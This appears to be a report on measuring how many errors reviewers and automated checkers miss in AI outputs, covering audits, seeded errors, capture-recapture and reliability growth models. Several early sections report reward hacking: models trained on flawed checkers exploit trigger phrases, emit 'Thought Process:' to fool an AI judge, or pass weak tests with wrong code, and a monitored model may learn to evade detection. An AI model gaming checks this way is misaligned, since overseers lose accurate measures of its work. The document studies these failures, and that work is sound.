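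To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues looked at how good the answers containing a trigger were before training, compared with the model's other answers to the same question. If the answers with the trigger were better than average, rewarding the trigger made accuracy level off too early. If they were worse, accuracy collapsed when the trigger was common, and the trigger tended to disappear when it was rare.

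The checker's initial miss rate predicted these results poorly. A checker that accepted close answers only on one side of the true value approved fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse model. Using an accurate checker at every tenth step mostly fixed the early plateau, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. Its accuracy recovered, but the flawed checker now approved nearly everything, so it was no longer useful for measurement.

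### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied flaws that already existed in a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each, whereas Egashira and colleagues planted theirs. Zhang trained one copy of a small model on those tests and another on a fuller set of about 105 tests per task, then scored both on new tasks with the fuller kind of test. The experiment used five pairs of runs, and Zhang repeated it with two other small models.

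The copy trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. In Zhang's analysis, the gap was plausibly no more than 0.75 points. Most of the extra reward did not reflect better performance, but training on the weak tests did little harm to the model's ability.

Among the programs that passed the weak tests, the share that were wrong didn't grow either. It was 14.5% early in training and 15.2% late, a difference small enough to be chance, and it didn't grow when training was continued to twice the length. In one of the other models, it fell.

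The share of approved programs that are wrong can hold steady while the miss rate, the share of wrong programs that get approved, rises. Suppose 50 of 100 programs pass the tests and 15% of those are wrong. If the tests never reject a correct program, the 50 that fail are all wrong too, so the tests miss 7.5 of 57.5 wrong programs, or 13%. If training raises the number that pass to 60 and 15% of those are still wrong, the tests miss 9 of 49, or 18%.

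Zhang's results fit the case in which training leaves undetected errors unchanged. The models wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training as after. When right and wrong programs for the same task both passed, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor either. All the reward went to wrong code only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed.

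Zhang could also predict which tasks would have the errors by sampling 16 programs per task from the model before training and checking how many passed the weak tests but failed the fuller ones. On the tasks this flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false approvals, compared with 2.1% on the rest. On new tasks with the same weakness, the copy trained on weak tests did 1.6 points worse, but a few tasks produced most of that difference, and it didn't clearly recur in the other models.

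Even the fuller tests were unreliable as gold labels. Zhang checked all 2,821 false approvals from the first model and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs. A forecaster who relied on the fuller tests would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as Zhang confirmed.

These were short tasks, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. For larger tasks, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares automatic tests with the judgement of people who maintain real software. In the SWE-bench benchmark, AI agents try to fix problems in open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that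 passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions.

Fewer than half of these solutions may have been wrong, because maintainers also reject working code that is badly written. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The study shows how much automatic tests can miss in realistic work, but not whether training widened the gap, because METR didn't compare the same agents before and after training.

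### AI judges

An AI judge can be even easier to exploit than a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge tended to approve answers that opened as if careful reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The judge missed this error, but anyone who looked at the outputs would notice it at once.

Subtler cases are more worrying. When a weak AI judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In another study, a judge without an answer key missed 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. That study compared different models, so it doesn't show what happens as one model trains. A model trained against a lie detector or other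 monitor may similarly learn to avoid detection.

The reference material given to a judge also affects how many errors it catches. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly counted four horses in a picture only because it overlooked one and invented another. They collected 30,000 answers that were right for the wrong reasons. An AI judge caught 50% of them when given only the correct final answer for comparison, and 82% when given a full worked solution. The second figure is probably too high, because the researchers had found these answers by using the same judge with the worked solutions. Errors that it missed both times never entered the collection.

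Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates for automatic checkers come from a fixed set of outputs, while the outputs a checker evaluates during training keep changing. They recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

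## Measuring how many errors reviewers miss

To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, a forecaster needs more information than the record of what they caught. There are three main ways to get it:

| Procedure | Main cost | What it estimates | Usual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against gold labels | Expert time | The miss rate | Repeats any mistakes in the gold labels |
| Seeded errors | Writing realistic errors | The detection probability of the planted errors | Too optimistic if planted errors are easier to catch |
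| Capture-recapture | Several separate reviews of the same outputs | The number of error types nobody found | Too low if some errors are much harder to catch |

All the outputs should come from one version of the model, because training changes both the errors the model makes and the chance that reviewers catch them. Developers should also keep the results out of training if they want to reuse the check.

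### Auditing against gold labels

In an audit, better-equipped people judge a sample of outputs that the reviewers have already judged:

1. Draw one random sample from the approved outputs and another from the rejected ones.
2. Give both samples to auditors without telling them the reviewers' verdicts. The auditors need more time, better tools or more information than the reviewers had, such as the full worked solutions that helped the AI judge tested by Lu and colleagues.
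3. Scale up the number of wrong outputs in each sample to the whole batch.
4. Divide the wrong outputs that reviewers approved by all the wrong outputs. The result is the miss rate.

Suppose reviewers have judged 10,000 outputs:

| Reviewers' verdict | Outputs | Audited | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,000 | 400 | 20 | 450 |
| Rejected | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 |

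The miss rate is 450 / 1,250, or 36%, and 12.5% of all outputs are wrong. Auditing only the approved outputs would take less work and still show that 5% of them are wrong, but it would not show what share of the errors the reviewers caught.

Twenty wrong outputs are too few for a precise answer. The 95% margin on that 5% is about two percentage points either way, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 45%, even if the figure for rejected outputs is exact. To estimate a share p to within a margin E, auditors need a sample of about

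n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

If about 5% of approved outputs are wrong, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 outputs, or 450 hours at 15 minutes each. If only 0.5% are wrong, the same relative precision takes about 19,000 outputs, so audits take more work as the model improves. Auditors can save some work by sampling more heavily where they expect errors, such as on tasks flagged by a test like Zhang's, and then weighting the results to match the whole batch.

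Once an audit has measured the reviewers, a forecaster can use their rejection rate to estimate the true error rate. Let r be the share of outputs they reject, M the miss rate, and F the share of right outputs they wrongly reject. If p is the true share of wrong outputs, then r = p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F, and so

p = (r − F) / (1 − M − F).

In the example, F is about 2.3% (200 of 8,750 correct outputs), and the formula returns 12.5%. Suppose developers then train the model, and the same reviewers reject only 7% of its new outputs. With the old miss rate, the formula gives an error rate of 7.6%, apparently a big improvement. But if training has raised the miss rate to 60%, the error rate is still 12.5%. An old miss rate is therefore of little use after training that could have changed it. The divisor is the same quantity J that determines whether training on a checker's verdicts helps or harms,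 and when it is close to zero, a small mistake in M or F changes the estimated error rate a lot.

Faulty gold labels can be a bigger problem than a small sample. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code for computer chips and used simulations to produce the gold labels. In six of the original 120 pairs of designs, the "buggy" design turned out to work correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers seemed to have missed. Most of the models also seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but this apparent weakness disappeared when Mahmud removed three of the faulty labels.

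Auditors should therefore recheck every apparent miss before counting it. They should also recheck some of the outputs that they and the reviewers both approved, or the corrections can only lower the estimated miss rate. Even then, the estimate will leave out errors that neither the reviewers nor the auditors can recognise.

A low miss rate may also just mean that a reviewer rejects almost everything. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. Reviewers also rejected some buggy designs for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but explained the actual defect in only 41%. A forecaster counting error types should count a catch only when the reviewer identified the actual mistake.

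### Planting known errors

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding software with errors, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). Reviewers check the material without knowing which errors were planted, and the share of planted errors they catch is used to estimate their probability of detecting an error.

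Say a developer plants 50 errors in a model's answers. Reviewers catch 40 of them, or 80%, and also find 60 natural errors. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, there were 60 / 0.8 = 75 natural errors, and 15 remain. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% range for the detection probability runs from about 69% to 91%, so between 6 and 27 natural errors might remain.

This range accounts for chance, but not for any difference in how hard planted and natural errors are to find. If reviewers catch only half of the natural errors, there were 120 and 60 remain, four times the forecast. Briand and colleagues cite the reliability researcher John Musa and his co-authors, who think planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones because realistic defects are hard to write.

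More recent tests have mostly had similar results. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, discovered artificial bugs significantly faster than natural ones, partly because the program that plants a bug has to put it in code it can reach, which tends to be easy to test. Mahmud compared the two kinds of bug in the same 42 chip designs. The 12 AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), so a forecaster who relied on the planted bugs would have estimated the miss rate at about a third of its true value. Each planted bug changed a single operation, whereas the real ones were mostly mistakes by AI models in code that otherwise looked right.

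Researchers at OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people found these bugs harder to catch than natural ones. But reviewers had already caught all the natural bugs in the comparison, so the result doesn't show that planted bugs are harder to catch than the natural ones reviewers miss.

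The person who plants the errors can make them easier or harder to find, but nobody knows what difficulty would match that of the errors nobody has found. Wen and colleagues' detector worked well only on planted faults, which shows how much a mismatch can matter.

It may be better to plant natural errors that one group of reviewers approved and an audit later exposed, and show them to different reviewers. These errors come from the model itself, and at least one reviewer has missed each of them, but they don't include errors that the auditors also missed. Developers must keep planted errors out of the training data, whatever their source.

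### Comparing what two reviewers find

Capture-recapture comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For errors, two reviewers check the same outputs separately. The first finds n₁ error types, the second finds n₂, and m types are on both lists. The second reviewer has found m of the first reviewer's n₁ types, which suggests a detection probability of m / n₁. The total is then

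N = n₂ / (m / n₁) = n₁n₂ / m.

If the reviewers find 30 and 24 types and share 18, the estimated total is 40. Together they found 36, so an estimated 4 remain. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) gives an equivalent shortcut, in which the number remaining is the number of types only the first reviewer found, times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found. Here that is 12 × 6 / 18 = 4.

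The formula assumes that the set of errors stays the same during the review, that the reviewers work independently, and that every error is equally easy to find. It also assumes that somebody can tell when two reviewers have found the same error, which is harder with a language model's mistakes than with marked animals. If the reviewers describe six of the 18 shared types so differently that nobody matches them, m falls to 12, the estimated total rises to 60, and the estimated number remaining rises from 4 to 18. This is one reason to decide on the grouping rule before counting.

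Equal difficulty is the assumption most likely to fail. Take 100 error types, of which half are easy, with a detection probability of 80% for each reviewer, and half are hard, with a detection probability of 10%. On average:

| Error types | Present | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 32 | 2 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 32.5 | 42.5 |

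The formula estimates a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 types. The reviewers have found 57.5 between them, so it predicts that about 5 remain, when 42.5 actually do. The estimate is too low because nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy errors, so each reviewer appears to catch 72% of all types instead of the actual 45%.

Sorting the errors first would solve the problem in principle. Applied to each row separately, the formula correctly gives 50 easy types and 50 hard ones. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam proposed a correction of this sort after finding that the usual estimates were too low. They split defects into groups by how many reviewers had found them. In the example, though, the two reviewers would have an average of only 0.5 hard errors in common. About 60% of the time they would have none in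 common, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

### Allowing for errors that are harder to find

Better estimators pay attention to the error types that only one reviewer found, since many such finds suggest that there are others nobody found. (The same reasoning can help to bound the rate of failures that users will meet.) The most widely recommended is the jackknife, which works out how much the list would shrink if one reviewer had stayed at home. Suppose k reviewers find D types in total, of which f were found by one reviewer only. Leaving out a reviewer loses f / k types on average. The simplest version of the jackknife multiplies this loss by k − 1 and adds it to the total:

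N = D + f(k − 1) / k.

An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao instead adds f² / 2g, where g is the number of types that exactly two reviewers found. With four reviewers and the same 100 errors, D is about 67, f is 15.9 and g is 10.1. The forecasts come out as follows:

| Method | Types forecast to remain |
|---|---|
| Assume all errors are equally easy to find | 1 |
| Jackknife | 12 |
| Chao | 12 |
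| True number | 33 |

The two estimators are much more accurate than the simple method, but they still leave out almost two-thirds of the remaining errors. They work best for errors that most reviewers miss but at least one finds.

These estimators can't account for errors that reviewers almost never detect. If we add 50 error types to the example, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being detected by a given reviewer, the true total rises by 50 but the jackknife estimate rises by only about 0.3, because four reviewers will usually find none of the new types.

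Briand and colleagues tested such estimators on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had checked separately, and compared the estimates with the known number of defects. One of the documents, for a cash machine, had 17 pages and 29 defects. The estimates were usually too low. No method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four reviewers, and even the jackknife was typically off by more than 27% with three. With four or five reviewers, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. The researchers recommended the jackknife because Chao's estimators sometimes gave totals that were far too high.

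Those percentages apply to the total, and the percentage error in the number remaining is larger. El Emam and colleagues cite a review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. If inspectors have found 57 of 100 defects and the estimated total is 10% too low, the estimate of the number remaining is 33 instead of 43, which is 23% too low. The test was also somewhat generous, because the "true" totals included only defects that somebody had eventually found.

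*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviewed research on the method since its introduction to software inspections in 1992. Most of the studies evaluated estimators, and most of those recommended the jackknife. The review also concluded that there was too little experience of using the method in practice. One later application, *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), treats successive batches of bug reports from a crowd of testers as the separate catches.

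Asking reviewers what share of the errors they think they found takes much less work. El Emam and colleagues asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom to check code and then estimate the percentage of its defects they had found. An engineer who found 15 and guessed 75% was implicitly estimating 20 in total. The median error of these totals was zero. This is impressive, but it means only that high and low guesses balanced, so individual estimates could still be far off. The engineers were also using a checklist on a familiar kind of document. People reviewing a model trained to please them may have much less idea of what they missed.

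### Why reviewers share blind spots

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems if they all miss the same errors. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. If the programs failed independently, two that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

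Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs tend to fail on the same ones even if their authors never meet. For two programs chosen at random,

chance that both fail = (average chance of failure)² + variance in difficulty.

Failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, which makes the variance zero.

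The same equation applies to reviewers who miss errors. In the earlier example, each reviewer misses 55% of the 100 errors on average. If their misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 0.55² of the errors, or about 30. The variance in difficulty adds 12, which gives the 42.5 in the table. With five reviewers, about 30 errors would remain that nobody found, compared with 5 if their misses were independent.

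In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Each of 27 students at two universities wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. More than one program failed on 1,255 of these tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

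About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and these shared faults were generally more obscure. For example, programmers testing whether three points lay on a straight line forgot that the angle they formed could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the shared ones. If the same is true of reviewers, the errors that survive review will be the ones another similar reviewer is least likely to catch.

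AI models also share blind spots. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against 115 expected. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Vague review guidelines could cause shared misses in the same way, even among reviewers with nothing else in common.

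Redundancy still helped. When three of the programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures. Similarly, a second reviewer can catch many errors that the first one missed, even when the overlap between them gives a poor estimate of how many errors remain.

Asking the same reviewer again gives the least independent second opinion. Mahmud asked each of three AI models for five verdicts per design, and 93% to 94% of the designs got five identical verdicts. Majority voting didn't improve accuracy. Capture-recapture would be very misleading here. If a model finds 60 error types on each of two passes and 57 are the same, the formula estimates a total of about 63, which is the number already found, no matter how many error types the model can't detect.

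People may not notice that a verdict isn't theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

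This 91% doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors, because the participants saw only one answer on the explanation page and were judging unfamiliar text in which the choice was often close. But it suggests that asking reviewers to confirm or justify a verdict is a poor substitute for a fresh review. Wu also found that bad verdicts are hard to detect from a reward model's accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the preferences in its training data were swapped.

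Reviewers who work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory, shows that programs developed by different methods are less likely to fail together. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), AI agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human more often noticed results that made no scientific sense. In three experiments, the human caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by some of the agents, but these included kinds of error that the agents were less suited to catch.

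Two reviewers who find many errors together may still give a poor capture-recapture estimate. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of 50 coding errors and 10% of 50 factual errors, and the other does the reverse. Together they find 82 of the 100 errors, compared with 57.5 for the two similar reviewers. But only 8 errors are caught by both, so the formula estimates a total of 253. A very high estimate may therefore mean that the reviewers have opposite strengths, while a low one usually means that they have the same strengths.

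### When AI helps the reviewers

In a 2024 OpenAI study, McAleese and colleagues tested whether AI could help reviewers find more errors. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of ChatGPT's programs. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed code for ChatGPT's training, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

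The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". This is direct evidence that reviewers had been approving wrong outputs, but it doesn't show what fraction of errors they missed.

AI models are far better reviewers now, and the best ones in Mahmud's test judged about 97% of designs correctly. Whether people review better with AI assistance is less clear, because they may accept its mistakes along with its corrections. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. The studies from 2022 and 2023 also showed no overall disadvantage.

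For estimating hidden errors, reviewers' accuracy matters most where the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller rise could have been due to chance. Having people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't produce this gap, but it helped them less where the model was right.

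Court staff may have done better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked court files with an AI assistant. They caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost by accepting the rest. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results: the value of an AI's advice depends on how much of its evidence the person already has. In an experiment where this overlap was fairly small, advice raised accuracy by 21 points, even though people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

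AI assistance also makes it harder to measure how many errors reviewers miss, because it gives them all the same hints. Suppose a model has 100 error types, an AI critic points out 40 of them, and two reviewers accept all 40. Each reviewer also has a 20% chance of finding each of the other 60. On average, each reviewer finds 52 types, and 42.4 of these are found by both. Capture-recapture then estimates that about 2 types were missed by both reviewers, when the actual number is about 38.

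The developer can avoid this by having the reviewers record their findings before they see the critic's. If the reviewers have already seen the critique, the forecaster can set aside the 40 types it contained and apply the formula to the rest. Each reviewer found 12 of the remaining types, and 2.4 of these were found by both, which gives the correct total of 60. The correction works perfectly here only because those 60 types are equally hard to find. If the critic has pointed out the easy errors, the ones left for the reviewers may differ much more in difficulty, which would again make the estimate too low.

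## Fitting a reliability growth curve to the review record

A reliability growth model needs only a record of how much reviewing people had done when they found each new error type, whereas capture-recapture needs several people to review the same outputs separately.

A rough forecast takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose reviewers find 80 new error types in their first 1,000 hours and 40 in the next 1,000. If finds keep halving, the following periods will produce 20, 10, 5 and so on, which add up to 40. In general, if reviewers find n₁ types in the first half of a review and n₂ in the second, the number still to find is about

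n₂² / (n₁ − n₂).

The forecast depends heavily on small differences in how the finds split between the two halves. If two of those 120 finds had come in the second half instead of the first, the forecast would be 49 instead of 40. If the two halves had produced equal numbers, the curve would give no finite forecast.

### Preparing the record

*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) contains a full example with real data, the weekly test records of four software releases at Tandem, which made computers for businesses that had to run without interruption. To keep the real figures confidential, Wood rescaled them so that the first release had exactly 100 defects and 10,000 hours of testing.

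The first decision is how to measure effort. Calendar time is a poor measure because testers may do a lot in one week and almost nothing in the next. On Release 4, a curve fitted to calendar time produced no estimate until week 15, when the estimate was 457 total defects. Four weeks later it was 85. Over the same weeks, curves fitted to hours of computer time produced estimates between 48 and 52, and testers and users eventually found 51 defects. The number of tests was also a poor measure because the testers ran many quick automatic tests early on.

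For people reviewing an AI model, the natural measure is hours of review. The number of outputs reviewed also works if each takes about the same effort. Wagner and Fischer (2016) explain in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* that engineers at Siemens counted "incidents", each one a task that a user performs. They warn that a test case counts for more than an ordinary task, because testers prefer cases that are likely to fail. An hour spent trying to provoke errors with difficult prompts likewise counts for more than one spent checking everyday answers, so it's safer to keep separate records for the two.

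The hours should include those of everyone whose findings are in the record. Groups testing other Tandem products reported many of the defects in Release 4, so Wood added their hours.

Next, someone has to apply the grouping rule and delete repeats. At Tandem, 30% to 40% of problem reports were duplicates or didn't describe a defect. The share will usually be higher for an AI model, because an error keeps appearing in its outputs until the next training update.

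Tandem's developers had sorted about half of the reports after one week and 90% after two, so the latest weeks of the record were always incomplete. Wood also fitted the curve to the raw reports and multiplied the result by the share that had turned out to be new defects. On Release 2 this gave a total of 171, reasonably close to the 184 from the sorted defects. This method is riskier for a model that developers haven't yet retrained, because reviewers keep meeting the same errors and the share of new ones falls.

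Wood also left out minor defects because testers rarely reported them. A forecast applies only to the kinds of error that reviewers report, so if they are told to ignore awkward phrasing, the curve contains no information about it.

The last step before fitting is to check that reviewers are finding errors less often over time. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, gives a test for the Jelinski–Moranda model. The test is to number the errors in the order reviewers found them, plot the time between each find and the one before, and draw the best straight line through the points. Unless the line slopes upwards, the model's best estimate of the total number of errors is infinite. If reviewers find errors more and more often at first and then less often, they may just have been learning the job. S-shaped growth curves allow for this slow start.

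### Four growth models

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, reviewers find each of N error types at the same rate φ per hour. N is unknown, and the fit has to estimate it. After i finds, new types turn up at the rate

φ(N − i).

By hour t, reviewers will on average have found N(1 − e^(−φt)) error types. If φ is 0.00069, for example, they find about half of the remaining types in every 1,000 hours.

The Goel–Okumoto model has the same curve, usually written a(1 − e^(−bt)). But here a is the average number of errors, and the actual number is random and could be somewhat higher or lower. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that forecasters can't tell from a single record which of these two models produced it, so with only one record they lose little by treating the models as the same.

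Both models assume that every error is equally easy to find. Littlewood (1981) challenged this assumption in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, proposing a model in which early fixes improve a program more than late ones, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Faults can differ very widely in how often they cause failures. Wagner and Fischer report that in older Siemens projects, each fault caused failures at 0.92 to 0.96 times the rate of the one ranked above it. At a ratio of 0.94, the hundredth fault causes failures about 450 times less often than the first.

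Littlewood's model draws each fault's rate from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, with parameters α and β. A fault that has survived t hours has an average rate of α/(β + t), so the longer it has survived, the harder it probably is to find. The expected number of finds is

N[1 − (β/(β + t))^α].

In the Musa–Okumoto model, the expected number of finds grows as a × ln(1 + bt). New finds become rarer but never stop, so the expected total is infinite. The model can therefore estimate how many new types the next 1,000 hours will produce, but not how many are left. The assumption of infinitely many faults need not be literally true. Wood points out that programmers rewrite software before anyone has found all its defects, so the assumption can be close enough for as long as the product lasts.

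| Model | Expected finds after t hours | Total | Can error types differ in difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | N(1 − e^(−φt)) | Finite | No |
| Goel–Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | Finite | No |
| Littlewood | N[1 − (β/(β + t))^α] | Finite | Yes |
| Musa–Okumoto | a × ln(1 + bt) | Infinite | Yes |

Miller found that all four models belong to one family. If α in Littlewood's model is very large, the error types are almost equally hard to find, and the curve becomes that of Jelinski–Moranda or Goel–Okumoto. As α approaches zero, more and more of the types are extremely hard to find, and the curve becomes Musa–Okumoto's.

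Because the curves blend gradually into one another, Miller writes, there is "no sharp demarcation" between a finite and an infinite total when the record covers a limited time. This makes it hard to estimate how many errors remain, since two models can fit the errors found so far about equally well even if one implies that 40 types remain and the other implies no limit.

*Good enough reliability models*, a 2024 blog post, argues that there is too little data to say that any of the proposed models consistently predicts better than the others. Littlewood's model is more realistic than Goel–Okumoto's but has three parameters to estimate instead of two. Barendregt and van Pul warn in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model* that the model's equations can have more than one solution, so it's wise to run the fitting program from several starting values and compare the results.

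### Working through Tandem's first release

Tandem's testers found 100 defects in the first release, about 66 in the first 5,000 hours and 34 in the second 5,000. The rough formula gives 34² / (66 − 34), or about 36 defects still to be found.

A proper fit uses every week of the record. Wood got the best results from the Goel–Okumoto curve and a simple form of least squares. For each week, this method squares the difference between the curve's value and the number of defects found so far. A spreadsheet can then search for the values of a and b that minimize the sum of these squares. With all 20 weeks of data, the fit gives a = 133 defects and b = 0.000148 per hour. Testers had found 100 defects, so the forecast was 33 remaining. Customers and Tandem's staff found 34 in the first year of use.

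At the fitted rate of 0.000148 per hour, finding half of the remaining defects takes about 4,700 more hours of testing. Reducing the 33 defects to 10 would have taken ln(33/10) / 0.000148, or about 8,100 hours, four-fifths the length of the whole test.

The forecast would have been different in other weeks:

| Week | Test hours | Found | Estimated total | Forecast remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
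| 10 | 5,823 | 75 | 98 | 23 |
| 12 | 7,083 | 86 | 116 | 30 |
| 14 | 7,846 | 93 | 129 | 36 |
| 17 | 8,923 | 99 | 139 | 40 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 | 133 | 33 |

Wood's rule of thumb is that the estimated total should change by no more than 10% from one week to the next. At Tandem, the estimates usually stabilized after about 60% of the calendar time or 70% of the test hours. Earlier fits can be far off. For Release 3, where the final estimate was 84 defects, the spreadsheet's week 7 estimate was 5,000 when Wood entered test hours and 400 when the same effort was entered as a percentage of the plan.

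The 10% rule is too lenient for estimating how many defects remain. Release 1 passed it every week from week 10 on, yet the forecast of remaining defects rose from 23 to 40 by week 17, because small changes in the same direction added up. A stricter test would apply the rule to the number remaining and compare forecasts several weeks apart as well as consecutive ones.

The forecast also depends on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood, a standard alternative, chooses the parameters that make the observed record most probable. With the same data and curve, its forecast fell from 53 remaining errors in week 14 to 22 in week 20.

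The choice of curve mattered far more. Wood fitted nine models to Release 1. In week 20, an S-shaped version of Goel–Okumoto estimated a total of 102 defects, leaving 2 undiscovered. Littlewood's model (Wood calls it the Pareto model) estimated 462, leaving 362. Musa–Okumoto has no finite total, so Wood had to choose a cut-off point, which gave 160.

The simplest model predicted the number of defects people reported in the first year much better than the more realistic one did. But those reports left out any defects that nobody ran into. The result therefore shows that 362 was a very poor forecast of the first year's reports, but it doesn't show that the software contained only 134 defects.

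### The other releases and the margin of error

At the end of testing, the forecasts for the four releases compared with the first year of use as follows:

| Release | Found in testing | Forecast remaining | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so the 8 reports don't show whether 64 was a bad estimate of the number of defects remaining. A developer who first releases an AI model to a small group will face the same problem, because a low number of error reports may mean that the model has few errors or that the trial was small.

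Release 3 was mostly the same software as Release 2 with some additions, and its testing began before testing of Release 2 had ended. Wood therefore combined the two releases and used a two-stage method. The method fits one curve to the defects found before the new code was added and another to those found afterward. It then adjusts the discovery times to estimate when the defects would have been found if all the code had been present from the start. The forecast for the two releases together was 33 defects, and users found 28.

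Wood had to adapt the data or the method for every release except the first, and acknowledges that no single procedure worked throughout. Wood says the need for these changes was clear during testing, not just in hindsight. This is hard to accept fully for Release 2, since Wood also writes that the team examined that release in detail because its forecast had been much too high. The close matches are encouraging, but they partly reflect choices that a forecaster with a new product would have to make without knowing the outcome.

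The confidence intervals were wide. In week 19 of Release 4, when testers had found 42 defects, maximum likelihood gave an estimated total of 62, with a 90% interval from 51 to 106, so between 9 and 64 defects could have remained. Least squares gave narrower intervals, but some excluded the total at which its estimates later stabilized, and others included totals below the number of defects testers had already found. Wood considered the wide intervals the most believable, though not satisfactory. The 90% interval was often more than twice as wide as the forecast number of remaining defects. It is also calculated as if the chosen curve were right, so it leaves out the disagreement between models.

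### Why hidden errors barely affect the curve

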